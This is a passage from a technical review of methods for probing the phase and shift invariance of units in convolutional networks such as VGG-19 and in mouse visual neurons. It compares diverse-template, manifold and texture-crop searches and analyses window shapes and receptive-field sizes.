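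Their distance compares texture statistics, according to Cadena and colleagues. If these statistics are sums over all positions, as in the texture model of Gatys and colleagues, they hardly change when a texture shifts. The distance would then do little to steer the search toward shifted copies of the same texture, so it would be poorly suited to revealing phase invariance.

### A minimum response for every image

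Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, adapted the method to real neurons. Researchers cannot calculate how a neuron's response would change with each pixel, so they trained networks to predict the responses of mouse neurons to photographs and ran the search on the average prediction of four networks. They first found each neuron's most exciting input (MEI), the image with the highest predicted response. Then they made 20 copies of it, added different noise to each, and changed the copies to minimise

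L = (1/n) Σᵢ max(c − rᵢ/r_MEI, 0) − λ minᵢ,ⱼ d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r_MEI is the predicted response to the MEI, and c is 0.85. The first term is zero once every image reaches 85% of the response to the MEI. Beyond that point, the search gains nothing from higher responses and can only improve by making the images more different. In the objective of Cadena and colleagues, by contrast, higher activation always counts.

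Ding and colleagues tried many values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.05 and kept the largest at which every image still reached 85%, so a strong image could not compensate for a weak one. They called the resulting set the neuron's varied exciting inputs (VEIs). The mouse neurons themselves also responded strongly to these images.

Their distance compares pixels within a mask covering the main part of the MEI, so it does not depend on what an earlier layer of a network ignores. After each step, the researchers reset every image to the same average brightness and contrast so that the search could not increase the distance just by changing either one. They smoothed the gradient to suppress fine noise but did not use a learned model of natural images.

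In simulations, a simple cell's VEIs all had the same phase, while a complex cell's VEIs had different phases. Ding and colleagues measured how varied a set was by taking the average pixel distance between its images and rescaling it to 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell. The average is easier to compare between sets of different sizes than the smallest distance, because it depends less on the number of images. For images evenly spaced on the phase circle, going from six images to 20 reduces the smallest distance from 1 radius to 0.31, but the average only from 1.49 to 1.34.

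The researchers also repeated the search on 97 neurons with different settings. They started from white noise instead of the MEI, tried a different network architecture, and measured distance by the predicted responses of the whole population of neurons instead of by pixels. In each case, the new images resembled the neuron's original VEIs more than the VEIs of other neurons did. This is a fairly weak test, since neurons often prefer very different patterns, but it suggests that the VEIs do not depend on one choice of settings.

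### A continuous family of images

A set of templates does not show how to get from one image to another. The average of two striped patches with opposite phases is a uniform grey image, which does not drive a complex cell. The response stays high only along the circle through the phases in between. In *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022) therefore set out to learn the whole set of effective images, whether it forms a circle or another shape. In *Learning and aligning single-neuron invariance manifolds in visual cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues add that isolated images make it hard to compare neurons whose receptive fields differ in size, position and orientation.

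Their method trains a small network to draw the images. Its inputs are the coordinates of a pixel and an extra number, z, and its output is the brightness of that pixel. Running the network over all the pixels with z fixed draws one image, and changing z draws another. Training maximises the target neuron's predicted response, as a fraction of its response to the MEI, plus a term that spreads the images out:

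c log [ mean of exp(s/τ) over nearby values of z / mean of exp(s/τ) over distant values of z ]

Here, s measures how similar two images are, c is the weight of the term, and τ adjusts how varied the images become. Nearby values of z must give similar images and distant values different ones, so the image changes gradually as z changes.

The researcher has to choose a shape for z. When Baroni and colleagues placed z on a circle, it matched the phase of a model complex cell almost perfectly. When they placed it on a line, the network covered only part of the circle, because the two ends of the line counted as distant and training pushed their images apart. They also tried using two numbers for z instead of one. For a model neuron that tolerated changes in both phase and orientation, one number came to control phase and the other orientation. For a complex cell, only one number had an effect,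 and for a simple cell, neither did. The method can therefore also indicate how many independent invariances a neuron has.

The researchers then applied the method to a network that predicted the responses of 458 neurons in macaque visual cortex, and found nearly exact phase invariance in the neurons they selected. They had used a separate index to select complex cells, so this result confirms a known invariance. Ding and colleagues later used a version of the method on their mouse neurons, and it produced images similar to their VEIs.

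The method would be harder to use on the grid unit in VGG-19. That unit tolerates horizontal shifts, vertical shifts, rotation and changes in background colour, so the method would need at least four numbers. Baroni and colleagues tested it with only one or two. When they gave the network one number for a neuron with two invariances, the network learned only some of the images that drive the neuron.

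A single continuous family also cannot cover a set of images that falls into separate pieces. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, looked for separate pieces in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. They searched for images that held a unit at a fixed activation but looked as different as possible from an image that activated it strongly. Searches from random starting points ended farther from that image than searches that started at it, about 1.5 times as far in one middle layer. Wang and Ponce conclude that equally effective images often form separate groups, although this conclusion assumes that a search can reach every image in a connected group.

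Starting all the images from the MEI, as Ding and colleagues did, could therefore miss some groups. They got similar results when they started from white noise, which suggests that this was not a serious problem for the mouse neurons. Cadena and colleagues started from white noise.

### Searching without gradients

All these methods need derivatives. For a real neuron, researchers can only get derivatives from a predictive model, so the results depend on the model's accuracy. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that needs only the responses. A pretrained generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. An evolutionary algorithm proposes a batch of lists, scores the resulting images, and uses the scores to propose the next batch.

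Each image is scored on its distance from a reference image, usually the MEI, and on the change in the unit's response. The distance should be large and the change small. One image ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, so no λ is needed to combine them.

Tausani and colleagues tested this on 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, each of which detects one class of object. The images differed from the MEIs by an average pixel distance of 271, about 70% of the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. Rotating, moving or rescaling the MEI changed the pixels less, yet the most extreme of these changes reduced the response much more. The responses to the new images were still on average 34% weaker than the response to the MEI. Most of the images would fail the 85% minimum for VEIs, so the two methods' image sets are not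 directly comparable. The method also measures distance only from the reference image. Variety within a set comes from repeating the search with different random starts, and no term in the objective rewards differences between the results.

The researchers showed that the search still works when they measure only a small fraction of the units in the layer used to compare images. This matters for brain experiments, which can record only a small share of the neurons in an area. The researchers have not yet tried the method on living neurons.

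They also found that the kind of invariance a search reveals depends on where it measures distance. With pixel distances, the images differed from the MEI mainly in brightness and contrast. With distances in a middle layer, they differed in texture and colour, and with distances in a late layer, in viewpoint or the number of objects. Cadena and colleagues and Ding and colleagues limited changes in brightness and contrast by fixing the norm or contrast of their images. Shifting a high-contrast texture changes many pixels, so a search that uses pixel distances should favour such shifts. A search that uses distances in a layer whose units are already phase-invariant would not, so it could miss phase invariance in the unit being tested.

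## Synthesising a texture whose every crop drives the unit

A unit's diverse templates can vary in several ways at once, so they do not isolate the effect of position. To test position separately, Cadena and colleagues synthesised one image twice as large as the unit's receptive field, choosing its pixels to maximise the unit's average response across all patches of receptive-field size in the image. If the unit responds strongly to its preferred texture at every shift, some image should make all these responses high. No image can do this for a unit that responds only to a particular structure at a particular place, because the structure's position changes from one patch to the next.

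### The objective

The large image is the canvas, T, and each patch is a crop. Before a crop reaches the network, a window fades it out towards its edges. The search maximises

J(T) = (1/N) Σₛ y(w · cropₛ(T))

where s is the position of the crop's top left corner, N is the number of positions, w is the window and y is the unit's response. This search has one image to optimise instead of six. It also has no diversity term, since the crops come from different places on the canvas.

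The earlier stripe detector, the filter (−1, −1, 1, 1) with negative results set to zero, shows what happens when a unit depends on phase. Its receptive field is four pixels wide, so an eight-pixel canvas contains five crops. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the highest possible response is 2. The example leaves out the window.

| Canvas | Responses to the five crops | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.8 |
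| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0.8 |

Both canvases have a mean of 0.8, or 40% of the maximum, and no other canvas has a higher mean. A phase-invariant unit that gives 2 for these stripes at any offset would reach 100% with the first canvas. The canvases look quite different, since the first contains two complete copies of the detector's preferred pattern and the second contains a single edge that three crops share. So the canvas alone can be a poor guide to what a phase-sensitive unit detects.

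### One step of the search

A unit in conv3_1 has a receptive field 24 pixels wide. If "twice as large" means twice as wide and twice as high, its canvas measures 48×48 pixels. One step of gradient ascent then works like this:

1. Cut out every 24×24 crop. A crop can start at any of 25 positions in each direction, which gives 25×25 = 625 crops.
2. Multiply each crop by the window. The crop fades to the average ImageNet colour, which has a pixel value of zero, and not to black.
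3. Pass each crop through the network up to conv3_1. Its width shrinks from 24 to 22, 20, 10, 8, 6, 3 and finally 1, which leaves one response per channel.
4. Average the 625 responses in the chosen channel.
5. For each crop, calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the response. Multiply these derivatives by the window, put them back where the crop came from, and add up the overlapping patches.
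6. Change the canvas slightly in the direction of this sum.

The widths in step 3 assume the network runs without zero padding. With padding, a 24-pixel image would give 6×6 responses per channel. Cadena and colleagues report a single response per channel for images of this size, so the edge effects that Gatys and colleagues saw in the padded network should not affect the crops.

In symbols, the gradient at pixel p of the canvas is

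(1/N) Σₛ w(p − s) gₛ(p − s)

where gₛ holds the derivatives for the crop at position s, and the sum runs over the crops that contain p. A crop with a response of zero adds nothing, because rectification sets its derivatives to zero as well.

In the stripe example, only the first and last crops of the striped canvas contribute. Their derivatives add up to −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, so a gradient step would only increase the contrast of the stripes. For the single-edge canvas, the derivatives of the three middle crops add up to 0, −1, −2, −1, 1, 2, 1, 0, so a step would only sharpen the edge. Gradient ascent would stay at whichever of the two canvases it reached first.

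A successful search is therefore better evidence than a failed one. If every crop of a canvas drives the unit, such a texture exists, but if the unit responds weakly to the crops, the search may have missed a better canvas. Cadena and colleagues write that generating such a texture "is not possible" for shape units. This is plausible for a unit that needs a circle in one part of its receptive field, but one failed search can't prove it. Repeated failures from different starting points would be stronger evidence.

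Summing the gradients at every one-pixel offset probably also makes the canvas cleaner. *Feature Visualization* (2017) attributes checkerboard patterns in the gradient to strides and pooling. These patterns move with the crop, so their shifted copies should largely cancel.

### How well the crops cover the canvas

Some parts of the canvas matter much more than others because they appear in more crops. Each of the four central pixels lies in 24×24 = 576 of the 625 crops, a pixel in the middle of an edge lies in 24, and a corner pixel lies in only one. The average across the canvas is 156. The window increases the difference, because a corner pixel of the canvas appears only in the corner of a crop, where the window is almost zero.

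The average response therefore barely constrains the outermost pixels. If no other term in the objective affects them, they may stay close to their starting values, so the border of a finished canvas is weak evidence of what drives the unit.

The size of the canvas also determines which patterns the search can test. A canvas of width C and a receptive field of width R allow C − R + 1 offsets in each direction. When C is twice R, there are R + 1 offsets, enough to cover every phase of any pattern that repeats at least once per receptive field. A 30-pixel canvas would allow only seven offsets for a conv3_1 unit, enough to cover every phase of stripes with a period of up to 7 pixels, but not of a grid with lines 12 pixels apart.

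A larger canvas would be covered more evenly but would need more computation. At a width of 72 pixels, 676 pixels rather than four would lie in the full 576 crops, but the number of crops would rise to 49×49 = 2,401. Even with the smaller canvas, testing all 256 channels of conv3_1 at 1,000 steps per unit, the maximum in the template search, would mean passing 160 million crops through the network.

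The 625 crops are also far from independent. Two crops one pixel apart share 552 of their 576 pixels, and only four crops fit on the canvas without overlapping. This overlap doesn't matter for a regular grid, because the crops still include every phase. An irregular texture such as gravel has many more possible arrangements, and the search can find the one that drives the unit most strongly. A unit that responds strongly to every crop of a synthesised gravel texture tolerates shifts of that texture, but it may not respond as strongly to a photograph of other gravel.

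### Contrast and the image prior

Cadena and colleagues describe the fixed norm, image prior, optimiser and gradient rescaling they used for the template search, but they don't specify which of these they also used for the canvas. They maximised the average over all crops, but they don't say whether each step used every crop or only a sample.

The norm matters most because a rectified network's response grows roughly in proportion to contrast. Without a limit on contrast, comparing the crops with the templates would be meaningless.

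If the norm were fixed for the entire canvas instead, the search would gain most by concentrating contrast in the middle, because a central pixel contributes to up to 576 crops and a corner pixel to only one. Crops near the corners would then be fainter, and the unit would respond weakly to them even if it were perfectly phase-invariant.

The fairest comparison would give every windowed crop the same norm as the templates. In a related test, Cadena and colleagues averaged pairs of templates and rescaled the results to the templates' norm. They may have rescaled the crops too, but they do not say whether they did.

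Using the same prior would also require choosing its weight. PixelCNN++ sums log-probabilities over pixels, and the canvas has four times as many pixels as a template, so with the same α the prior would count about four times as much relative to the average response. Applying the prior to each crop instead would keep the original balance, but the window would make the crops look less like photographs.

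Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) control contrast differently in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They treat an image as a sum of waves, hold each wave's strength at its average in natural photographs, and let the search change only the waves' positions. This fixes the contrast of the entire image and prevents fine noise from building up. They also average the objective over random crops, but to get clearer images from deep networks, not to test for phase invariance.

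Their constraint would work poorly for the grid unit. A regular grid consists of a few strong waves and has no energy at most other frequencies, while photographs have some energy at every frequency. A search with fixed strengths could therefore never produce an exactly repeating grid.

### Maximising a whole channel

Researchers had already produced textures by maximising the average response of a whole channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used this objective for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*. Cadena and colleagues note that this objective is similar to their own if the image is large enough.

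The two differences are that the channel's units receive the image without a window and sample it only at the layer's stride. The table compares the number of crops on each canvas with the number of units whose receptive fields lie wholly inside the canvas. The counts assume VGG-19's standard padding.

| Layer of VGG-19 | Canvas width (pixels) | Crops | Units wholly inside the canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
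| conv1_2 | 10 | 36 | 36 |
| conv2_1 | 20 | 121 | 36 |
| conv2_2 | 28 | 225 | 64 |
| conv3_1 | 48 | 625 | 36 |
| conv3_2 | 64 | 1,089 | 64 |
| conv3_3 | 80 | 1,681 | 100 |
| conv3_4 | 96 | 2,401 | 144 |

On a 48-pixel canvas, a conv3_1 channel has 144 units, but 108 of them have receptive fields that include some of the padding around the image. The other 36 all have the same pixel alignment, out of 16 possible ones. A canvas could therefore drive these 36 units strongly and still produce weak responses when shifted by one or two pixels.

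Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reduced this problem by randomly shifting the image before each step, by up to 16 pixels and then by up to another 8. They also varied its size and angle slightly. Over 2,560 steps, the random shifts expose the units to many alignments, so the image has to drive them at most offsets, much as it does when the search averages over all crops.

Both objectives have a drawback that Cadena and colleagues illustrate with a shape unit in conv3_1. When they maximised this unit alone, they got a circular pattern in the upper right of the receptive field, with rays pointing towards the lower left. When they maximised its response to all crops of a larger canvas, they got a field of oriented edges without the circular pattern that drives the unit.

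The circle disappears, probably because complete copies of it would drive the unit in very few crops. If the pattern fills the receptive field, only four complete copies fit on the canvas, and each is in the right place for one crop. Even if the unit tolerated shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the four copies would drive it in only 36 of the 625 crops, or about 6%. A field of edges that matches part of the pattern everywhere could produce a higher average response, even if each crop produced only 20% of the maximum.

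A texture-like canvas is therefore not evidence that a unit detects texture. Cadena and colleagues could still tell the two kinds of unit apart by comparing the average response to the crops with the average response to the unit's diverse templates. The crops drive the shape unit much less than its templates do. A channel visualisation alone does not provide this comparison.

### Matching an example texture

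The best-known method for synthesising textures with VGG-19 has a different goal. Gatys and colleagues start from a photograph of a texture and search for a new image with the same statistics. If Fᵢₖ is the response of channel i at position k, the statistics of a layer are the sums

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

for every pair of channels i and j. Together they form the layer's Gram matrix.

On the repeating stripes from earlier, the filter (−1, −1, 1, 1) gives 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, and its opposite, (1, 1, −1, −1), gives 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0. The squares of each channel's responses sum to 8, and the products of the two channels' responses at each position sum to 0. Shifting the stripes by one pixel moves the responses but leaves these sums unchanged.

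The search starts from white noise and minimises the squared differences between the Gram matrices of the photograph and the new image:

E = 1/(4N²M²) Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Ĝᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of channels in the layer, M is the number of positions, and Ĝ is the Gram matrix of the new image. The total loss is a weighted sum of E over several layers. When Gatys and colleagues matched all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the results were almost indistinguishable from the original textures. The same procedure failed in a network with random weights.

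Matching all these layers means matching about 852,000 numbers. Using only the first convolutional layer and the first four pooling layers reduced the count to about 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality. Matching only the average response of each channel in these five layers, a total of 1,024 numbers, still produced interesting textures.

This last version is closely related to the crop objective. It matches 1,024 channel averages to those of a photograph, while Cadena and colleagues maximise one such average and leave the others free. Because their method uses no photograph, the researcher doesn't have to guess which texture a unit prefers. A unit's preferred texture may not occur in any photograph, and a texture that closely matches a photograph may contain nothing that drives the unit.

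The example-based method also sometimes failed on very regular man-made structures, such as brick walls, so it may be a poor choice for a unit that prefers a regular grid. Like the crop objective, it turns shapes into textures, keeping the local structure of a photographed object but losing its overall arrangement.

Gatys and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling, which improved the gradient flow and gave slightly cleaner images. Average pooling passes the gradient back to all four units in each square, rather than to only one as max pooling does. The replacement is harmless when the aim is a convincing texture, but it would change the behaviour of a unit under test, so a crop search that used it would find the best texture for a slightly different unit.

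### A recipe for neurons

Ding and colleagues adapted the crop objective to their models of mouse neurons. They cut random crops from a large texture with a mask based on the neuron's MEI, and optimised the texture so that the crops drove the model neuron strongly. They used the same loss as for the neuron's VEIs, except that the images all had to come from the same texture.

Using random crops reduces the computation in each step but adds noise. If the responses varied by 20% from crop to crop, the average over 20 random crops would typically be off by about 4.5%. These errors differ between steps, so they should mostly cancel over a long search.

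Ding and colleagues' loss penalises only responses below 85% of the response to the MEI, so it also favours textures whose crops drive the unit more evenly. Suppose that half the crops from one texture reach 100% of that response and the other half reach 40%, while all the crops from a second texture reach 70%. The average is 70% for both, so Cadena and colleagues' objective ranks them equally. The average shortfall from 85% is 22.5 percentage points for the first texture and 15 for the second, so Ding and colleagues' loss favours the second. This preference is closer to the definition of phase invariance, which requires a high response at every offset.

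The added diversity term rewards textures whose crops differ. Without it, a unit that detected a uniform patch of colour would get a perfect score on a uniform canvas, where shifting the crop changes nothing. But the term also discourages exact repetition. If stripes repeat every 4 pixels, only four phases are possible at one-pixel steps, so at least five of any 20 crops are identical. The distance between them is zero, and the search can increase it by making the stripes irregular. This could slightly reduce the response of a unit that prefers regular stripes.

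As in the VEI search, Ding and colleagues blurred the gradient with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation one pixel and lowered the learning rate late in the search. By the formula for a Gaussian, the blur reduces changes with a period of 3 pixels by a factor about eight times larger than it does changes with a period of 16 pixels. Dividing by √f, as Cadena and colleagues did for the templates, reduces them by a factor only 2.3 times larger. Fine detail can still develop if the gradient keeps adding it over many steps, but more slowly.

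As with the VEIs, the researchers also reset the mean and contrast after each step, here to 0 and 0.25 for every crop. Because this applies to each crop rather than the whole texture, the search cannot raise the average by concentrating contrast in the middle. Any difference in the model neuron's response to two crops must then come from their patterns, not their brightness or contrast.

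## The shape and width of the window

The window multiplies every crop before the network receives it, so it affects both the canvas and the unit's score. Cadena and colleagues chose a round window that leaves the middle of the crop almost unchanged and fades out the rest. They don't explain why they windowed the crops, but there are two likely reasons.

A hard edge is itself a pattern that a unit may detect. Suppose a mask hides the left two of the four pixels that the stripe detector covers, and the canvas is uniformly bright. Every crop then reaches the detector as 0, 0, 1, 1, which is its preferred pattern, so the detector gives its maximum response of 2 at every offset. It is still sensitive to phase, but its response doesn't change because the edge of the mask stays in place while the canvas moves underneath.

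A crop that exactly fills a unit's receptive field has no visible border if the network adds no padding, because the unit receives no input from outside the crop. An edge appears if a sharp mask cuts into the receptive field or padding surrounds the crop. An edge is also visible in animal experiments, where the crop appears against a grey screen.

The other likely reason is that a unit's best single images have most of their contrast near the centre of the patch. Without a window, the crops would have as much contrast at their edges as at their centre. This outer texture could raise or lower the response, so the comparison with the templates would no longer depend only on how well the unit tolerates shifts.

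### The formula

Cadena and colleagues give the weight of a pixel as

w(r) = exp(−(r/σ)⁴)

where r is the distance from the centre of the crop and σ sets the width. They chose σ so that the receptive field is about 2.5σ wide. For a unit in conv3_1, with a receptive field of 24 pixels, σ is 24/2.5 = 9.6 pixels. At 4.8 pixels from the centre, r/σ is 0.5, its fourth power is 0.0625, and the weight is exp(−0.0625) = 0.94.

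The table compares this window with a Gaussian, which has a square instead of a fourth power, for the same σ.

| Distance from the centre (pixels) | Weight with a fourth power | Weight with a square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.8 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 8.8 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 12 (middle of an edge) | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 17 (corner) | below 0.001 | 0.04 |

A Gaussian with a σ of 7.7 pixels would also fall to 0.09 at the middle of an edge, but its weight 4.8 pixels from the centre would be only 0.68. The fourth power keeps the centre of the texture close to full contrast while fading most of the border.

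The window fades from 0.9 to 0.1 over about 6.4 pixels, which weakens the artificial edge but doesn't remove it. On a uniformly bright canvas, the stripe detector's response to the steepest part of the fade is about 0.6, compared with 2 for a hard edge.

The window also turns a uniform canvas into a round spot, about 17.5 pixels wide at half its brightness and always in the centre of the crop. A unit that detects such a spot would respond equally to every crop, even if moving a real spot by a few pixels would stop the unit from responding. Subtracting each crop's average colour before applying the window would prevent this.

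### Windows that are too narrow or too wide

None of the studies discussed here measured how the shift-invariance index changes with window width. Cadena and colleagues report only the ratio of 2.5, so the effects of other widths are inferred.

Halving σ to 4.8 pixels would leave a spot about 9 pixels wide at half strength. In a grid with lines 12 pixels apart, two neighbouring lines could then lie 6 pixels on either side of the centre, where the weight is only 0.09. The crop would show one line or crossing clearly, but not the spacing between lines. It would also show only a short piece of a circular contour, so a canvas full of similar edges might activate a circle detector at most offsets. The test could then no longer distinguish a texture unit from a shape unit, because the window would show too little of a pattern for its arrangement to matter.

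A narrow window would not necessarily raise the index, though, because the index divides the response to windowed crops by the response to unwindowed templates. A narrow window removes part of the pattern, which lowers the response to the crops but not the response to the templates.

This can matter even at the width that Cadena and colleagues used. The shape unit from the previous section has its circular pattern in the upper right of the receptive field. At a point 6 pixels to the right of the centre and 6 pixels above it, the window has a weight of 0.54, so even a crop that matched the unit's template exactly would show this part at about half its contrast. Some of the drop in such a unit's score could come from the window rather than from the unit's sensitivity to phase. Applying the same window to the templates would separate the two effects, but Cadena and colleagues don't report this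 control.

If the window is too wide, the outer texture keeps nearly full contrast. With a σ of 24 pixels, the weight at the middle of an edge would be 0.94. Any padding or grey screen around the crop would then create a hard edge again. In an unpadded network there would be no edge, but the crops would have strong contrast where the templates have little.

In the closest measurement, Ding and colleagues replaced part of a neuron's MEI with texture and varied the size of that part. The predicted response generally fell as the textured area grew. This does not test window width, because the rest of the image still showed the MEI's original pattern.

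### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

The width of 2.5σ refers to the entire receptive field, also called the theoretical one, and not to the smaller effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel. For n layers of k×k filters with equal weights and a stride of one, the Gaussian that approximates this influence has a standard deviation of

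√(n(k² − 1)/12)

Twenty layers of 3×3 filters give an effective receptive field with a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels and a theoretical field 41 pixels wide. Eighty layers double the standard deviation to 7.3 pixels but roughly quadruple the theoretical width to 161 pixels. The effective field therefore takes up a smaller share of the theoretical field in deeper stacks.

The formula also gives a rough estimate for VGG-19. The variances of successive layers add, each multiplied by j², where j is the spacing of the layer's inputs in image pixels. A 3×3 convolution adds 2j²/3. A 2×2 pooling layer adds j²/4 if each of its four inputs is equally likely to be the largest. For conv3_1 the total is 18.6, so the standard deviation is 4.3 pixels.

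Under the same assumptions, a pixel on the middle row 4.5 pixels from the centre has 71% as many routes to the unit as a central pixel, and its window weight is 0.95. At 8.5 pixels the figures are 18% and 0.54, and at the border they are about 1% and 0.13. Over the whole crop, the window removes 56% of the total pixel weight but only about 19% of the routes, so it mostly fades pixels that contribute little to the unit.

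The next table applies the calculation to the seven layers that Cadena and colleagues examined, assuming a ratio of 2.5 in each.

| Layer of VGG-19 | Receptive field (pixels) | σ of the window | Standard deviation of the influence | σ divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| conv2_1 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| conv2_2 | 14 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| conv3_1 | 24 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
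| conv3_2 | 32 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| conv3_3 | 40 | 16.0 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| conv3_4 | 48 | 19.2 | 7.1 | 2.7 |

A window set to a fixed share of the theoretical field is therefore relatively wider in later layers. This difference affects any comparison of the index between layers, although it is probably small between neighbouring layers.

These estimates assume equal weights, and training changes the weights. Luo and colleagues studied a residual network for labelling street scenes, whose top units have a theoretical field of 505 pixels. The effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150 during training. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) compares theoretical and measured widths in a network trained to recognise scenes. The measured width was 17.8 pixels out of 19 in the earliest layer listed and 72 out of 195 in the last. An early unit can therefore use nearly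 all of its theoretical field, so the ratio of 2.5 is more reasonable for the layers that Cadena and colleagues studied than for deep ones.

*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) measured the effective field at the last convolutional stage of several ResNets trained on ImageNet, by averaging the positive derivatives over many photographs and fitting a Gaussian to the result. In ResNet-50, the standard deviation was about 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically, and the theoretical field was 427 pixels wide. In ResNet-152, the theoretical field was 1,451 pixels wide, but the standard deviation was about 60. The effective field had stopped growing with depth, whereas Luo and colleagues had found that it grew with the square root of depth.

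For those ResNet-50 units, a window with a σ of 427/2.5 = 171 pixels would fall to half its height 156 pixels from the centre. In the fitted Gaussian, a pixel at that distance has only about 5% of the central pixel's influence, so the window would barely restrict what the unit uses.

Kim and colleagues also found a checkerboard pattern within the effective fields, with large differences in influence between neighbouring pixels. They trace it to odd-sized filters that move in steps of two, which cover some pixels more often than others. A smooth window cannot correct for this. The 2×2 pooling squares in VGG-19 cover each position exactly once, so they should not cause the same imbalance.

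Kim and colleagues averaged over all the channels in a layer, which hides differences between units. A unit with a small pattern in one corner and a unit with a grid across the whole patch have the same theoretical receptive field, but they would need different windows.

### A mask made from the neuron's best image

Ding and colleagues made a separate mask for each mouse neuron from its MEI:

1. Calculate how many standard deviations each pixel lies above the image's mean, and keep the pixels above 1.5.
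2. Close small holes and gaps between these pixels, and keep only the largest connected region.
3. Take the region's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains it.
4. Smooth the hull's edge with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 1.5 pixels.

At a straight edge, the smoothing makes the mask fade from 0.9 to 0.1 over about 3.8 pixels. The mask follows the position, size and elongation of the pattern, so it doesn't dim an off-centre pattern the way a round window would. In this respect it is closer to an effective receptive field than to a theoretical one.

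However, the mask depends on a single image. If another image drives the neuron through details outside the MEI's main region, the mask hides them. Keeping only the largest connected region can also leave out a separate part of the MEI that matters.

The threshold works only when the pattern covers just part of the image. If a pattern of equally bright and dark pixels fills a share f of an otherwise grey image, its bright pixels lie 1/√f standard deviations above the mean, so they pass the threshold only if f is below 44%. Cadena and colleagues' images are only as large as the receptive field, and a texture can fill most of them, so the recipe would need a different threshold for many VGG-19 units.

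Ding and colleagues used a tighter mask to search photographs for patches that drive a neuron. They shrank the mask until the predicted response to the masked MEI dropped below 95% of the original, which reduced differences in contrast at the mask's edge. The same criterion could set σ for each unit in VGG-19, by narrowing the window until the unit's response to its windowed templates begins to fall.

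### Contrast after masking

A mask changes an image's contrast as well as its visible area. If a texture has even contrast throughout, Cadena and colleagues' window keeps about 31% of the sum of its squared pixel values, which reduces its norm to about 56%. Their templates have half the average norm of photographic patches, so a canvas with about the same contrast as a photograph would produce masked crops with roughly that norm.

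Individual crops can still differ. A bright element keeps its full contrast at the centre but only half after a shift of 8.8 pixels. Two crops with equal norms before masking can therefore have unequal norms afterwards, and this difference could look like sensitivity to phase.

Ding and colleagues therefore applied the mask first and then reset the mean and contrast. They set the contrast, measured as the standard deviation of the pixel values over the whole image, to 0.25. They chose this value so that the contrast inside the mask, about 0.8, roughly matched that of the photographs on which they had trained the model. When they showed the images to mice, they fixed the mean and contrast of the screen's luminance instead. The area outside the mask was the same grey as the blank screen between images.

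The contrast is fixed over the whole image, so a larger mask spreads it over more pixels. Doubling the masked area reduces the contrast inside the mask by about 29%. This doesn't affect comparisons between images for one unit, because they all have the same mask, but it would affect a comparison of different window widths for that unit. If the norm of a crop stayed fixed, narrowing the window would increase the contrast of what remained in the centre, and the response could rise even though the crop showed less of the texture.

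## What the test found in VGG-19

Cadena and colleagues compared a unit's response to the crops with its response to the templates using one ratio, the shift-invariance index:

shift-invariance index = mean response to all windowed crops / mean response to the diverse templates

A unit that responds as strongly to the crops as to its templates has an index of 1. In VGG-19 the researchers found units near 1 and units far below it, often in the same layer. They had expected some phase invariance because they had earlier found that the layers around conv3_1 best predict the activity of V1 neurons, many of which are complex cells.

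### Crops that match the templates

The index also provides a check on the labels that Cadena and colleagues had given some units by eye. For what they call "a decent number" of the texture detectors in conv3_1, the crops looked like the templates and drove the unit about as strongly as the templates did. The shape detectors responded substantially less to the crops. Cadena and colleagues plot the whole layer as a histogram and set no cut-off between the two types, so they give no count of texture units.

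A score close to 1 is strong evidence of phase invariance for the texture on the canvas. Suppose no crop drives a unit more strongly than its templates do on average. With an index of 0.9, at most 20% of the crops can fall below half the average template response, because a larger share would pull the mean below 0.9. With an index of 0.6, up to 80% can. Middling scores are therefore much harder to interpret than high ones.

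For the other layers, the results are scatter plots with one point per channel. The plots cover the 1,280 channels in the six layers from conv2_1 to conv3_4. Conv1_2, the first layer for which the researchers made templates, has no such plot. Higher layers tend to be less shift-invariant than lower ones, and the researchers cite the four layers of block 3 as the clearest example. They report no averages, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

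The decline may be real, since later units combine more inputs, and a unit that needs several features in a fixed arrangement cannot tolerate a shift of the whole pattern. But the search also gets harder with depth, because the canvas grows from 400 pixels for a conv2_1 unit to 9,216 for a conv3_4 unit. A search that ends at a poor canvas lowers the index even if the unit is invariant.

Studies with other measures have found the opposite trend. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) showed AlexNet 362 simple white shapes at different positions. They scored each unit on whether it preferred the same shapes at every position. This score rose steeply with depth and was far lower in an untrained copy of the network.

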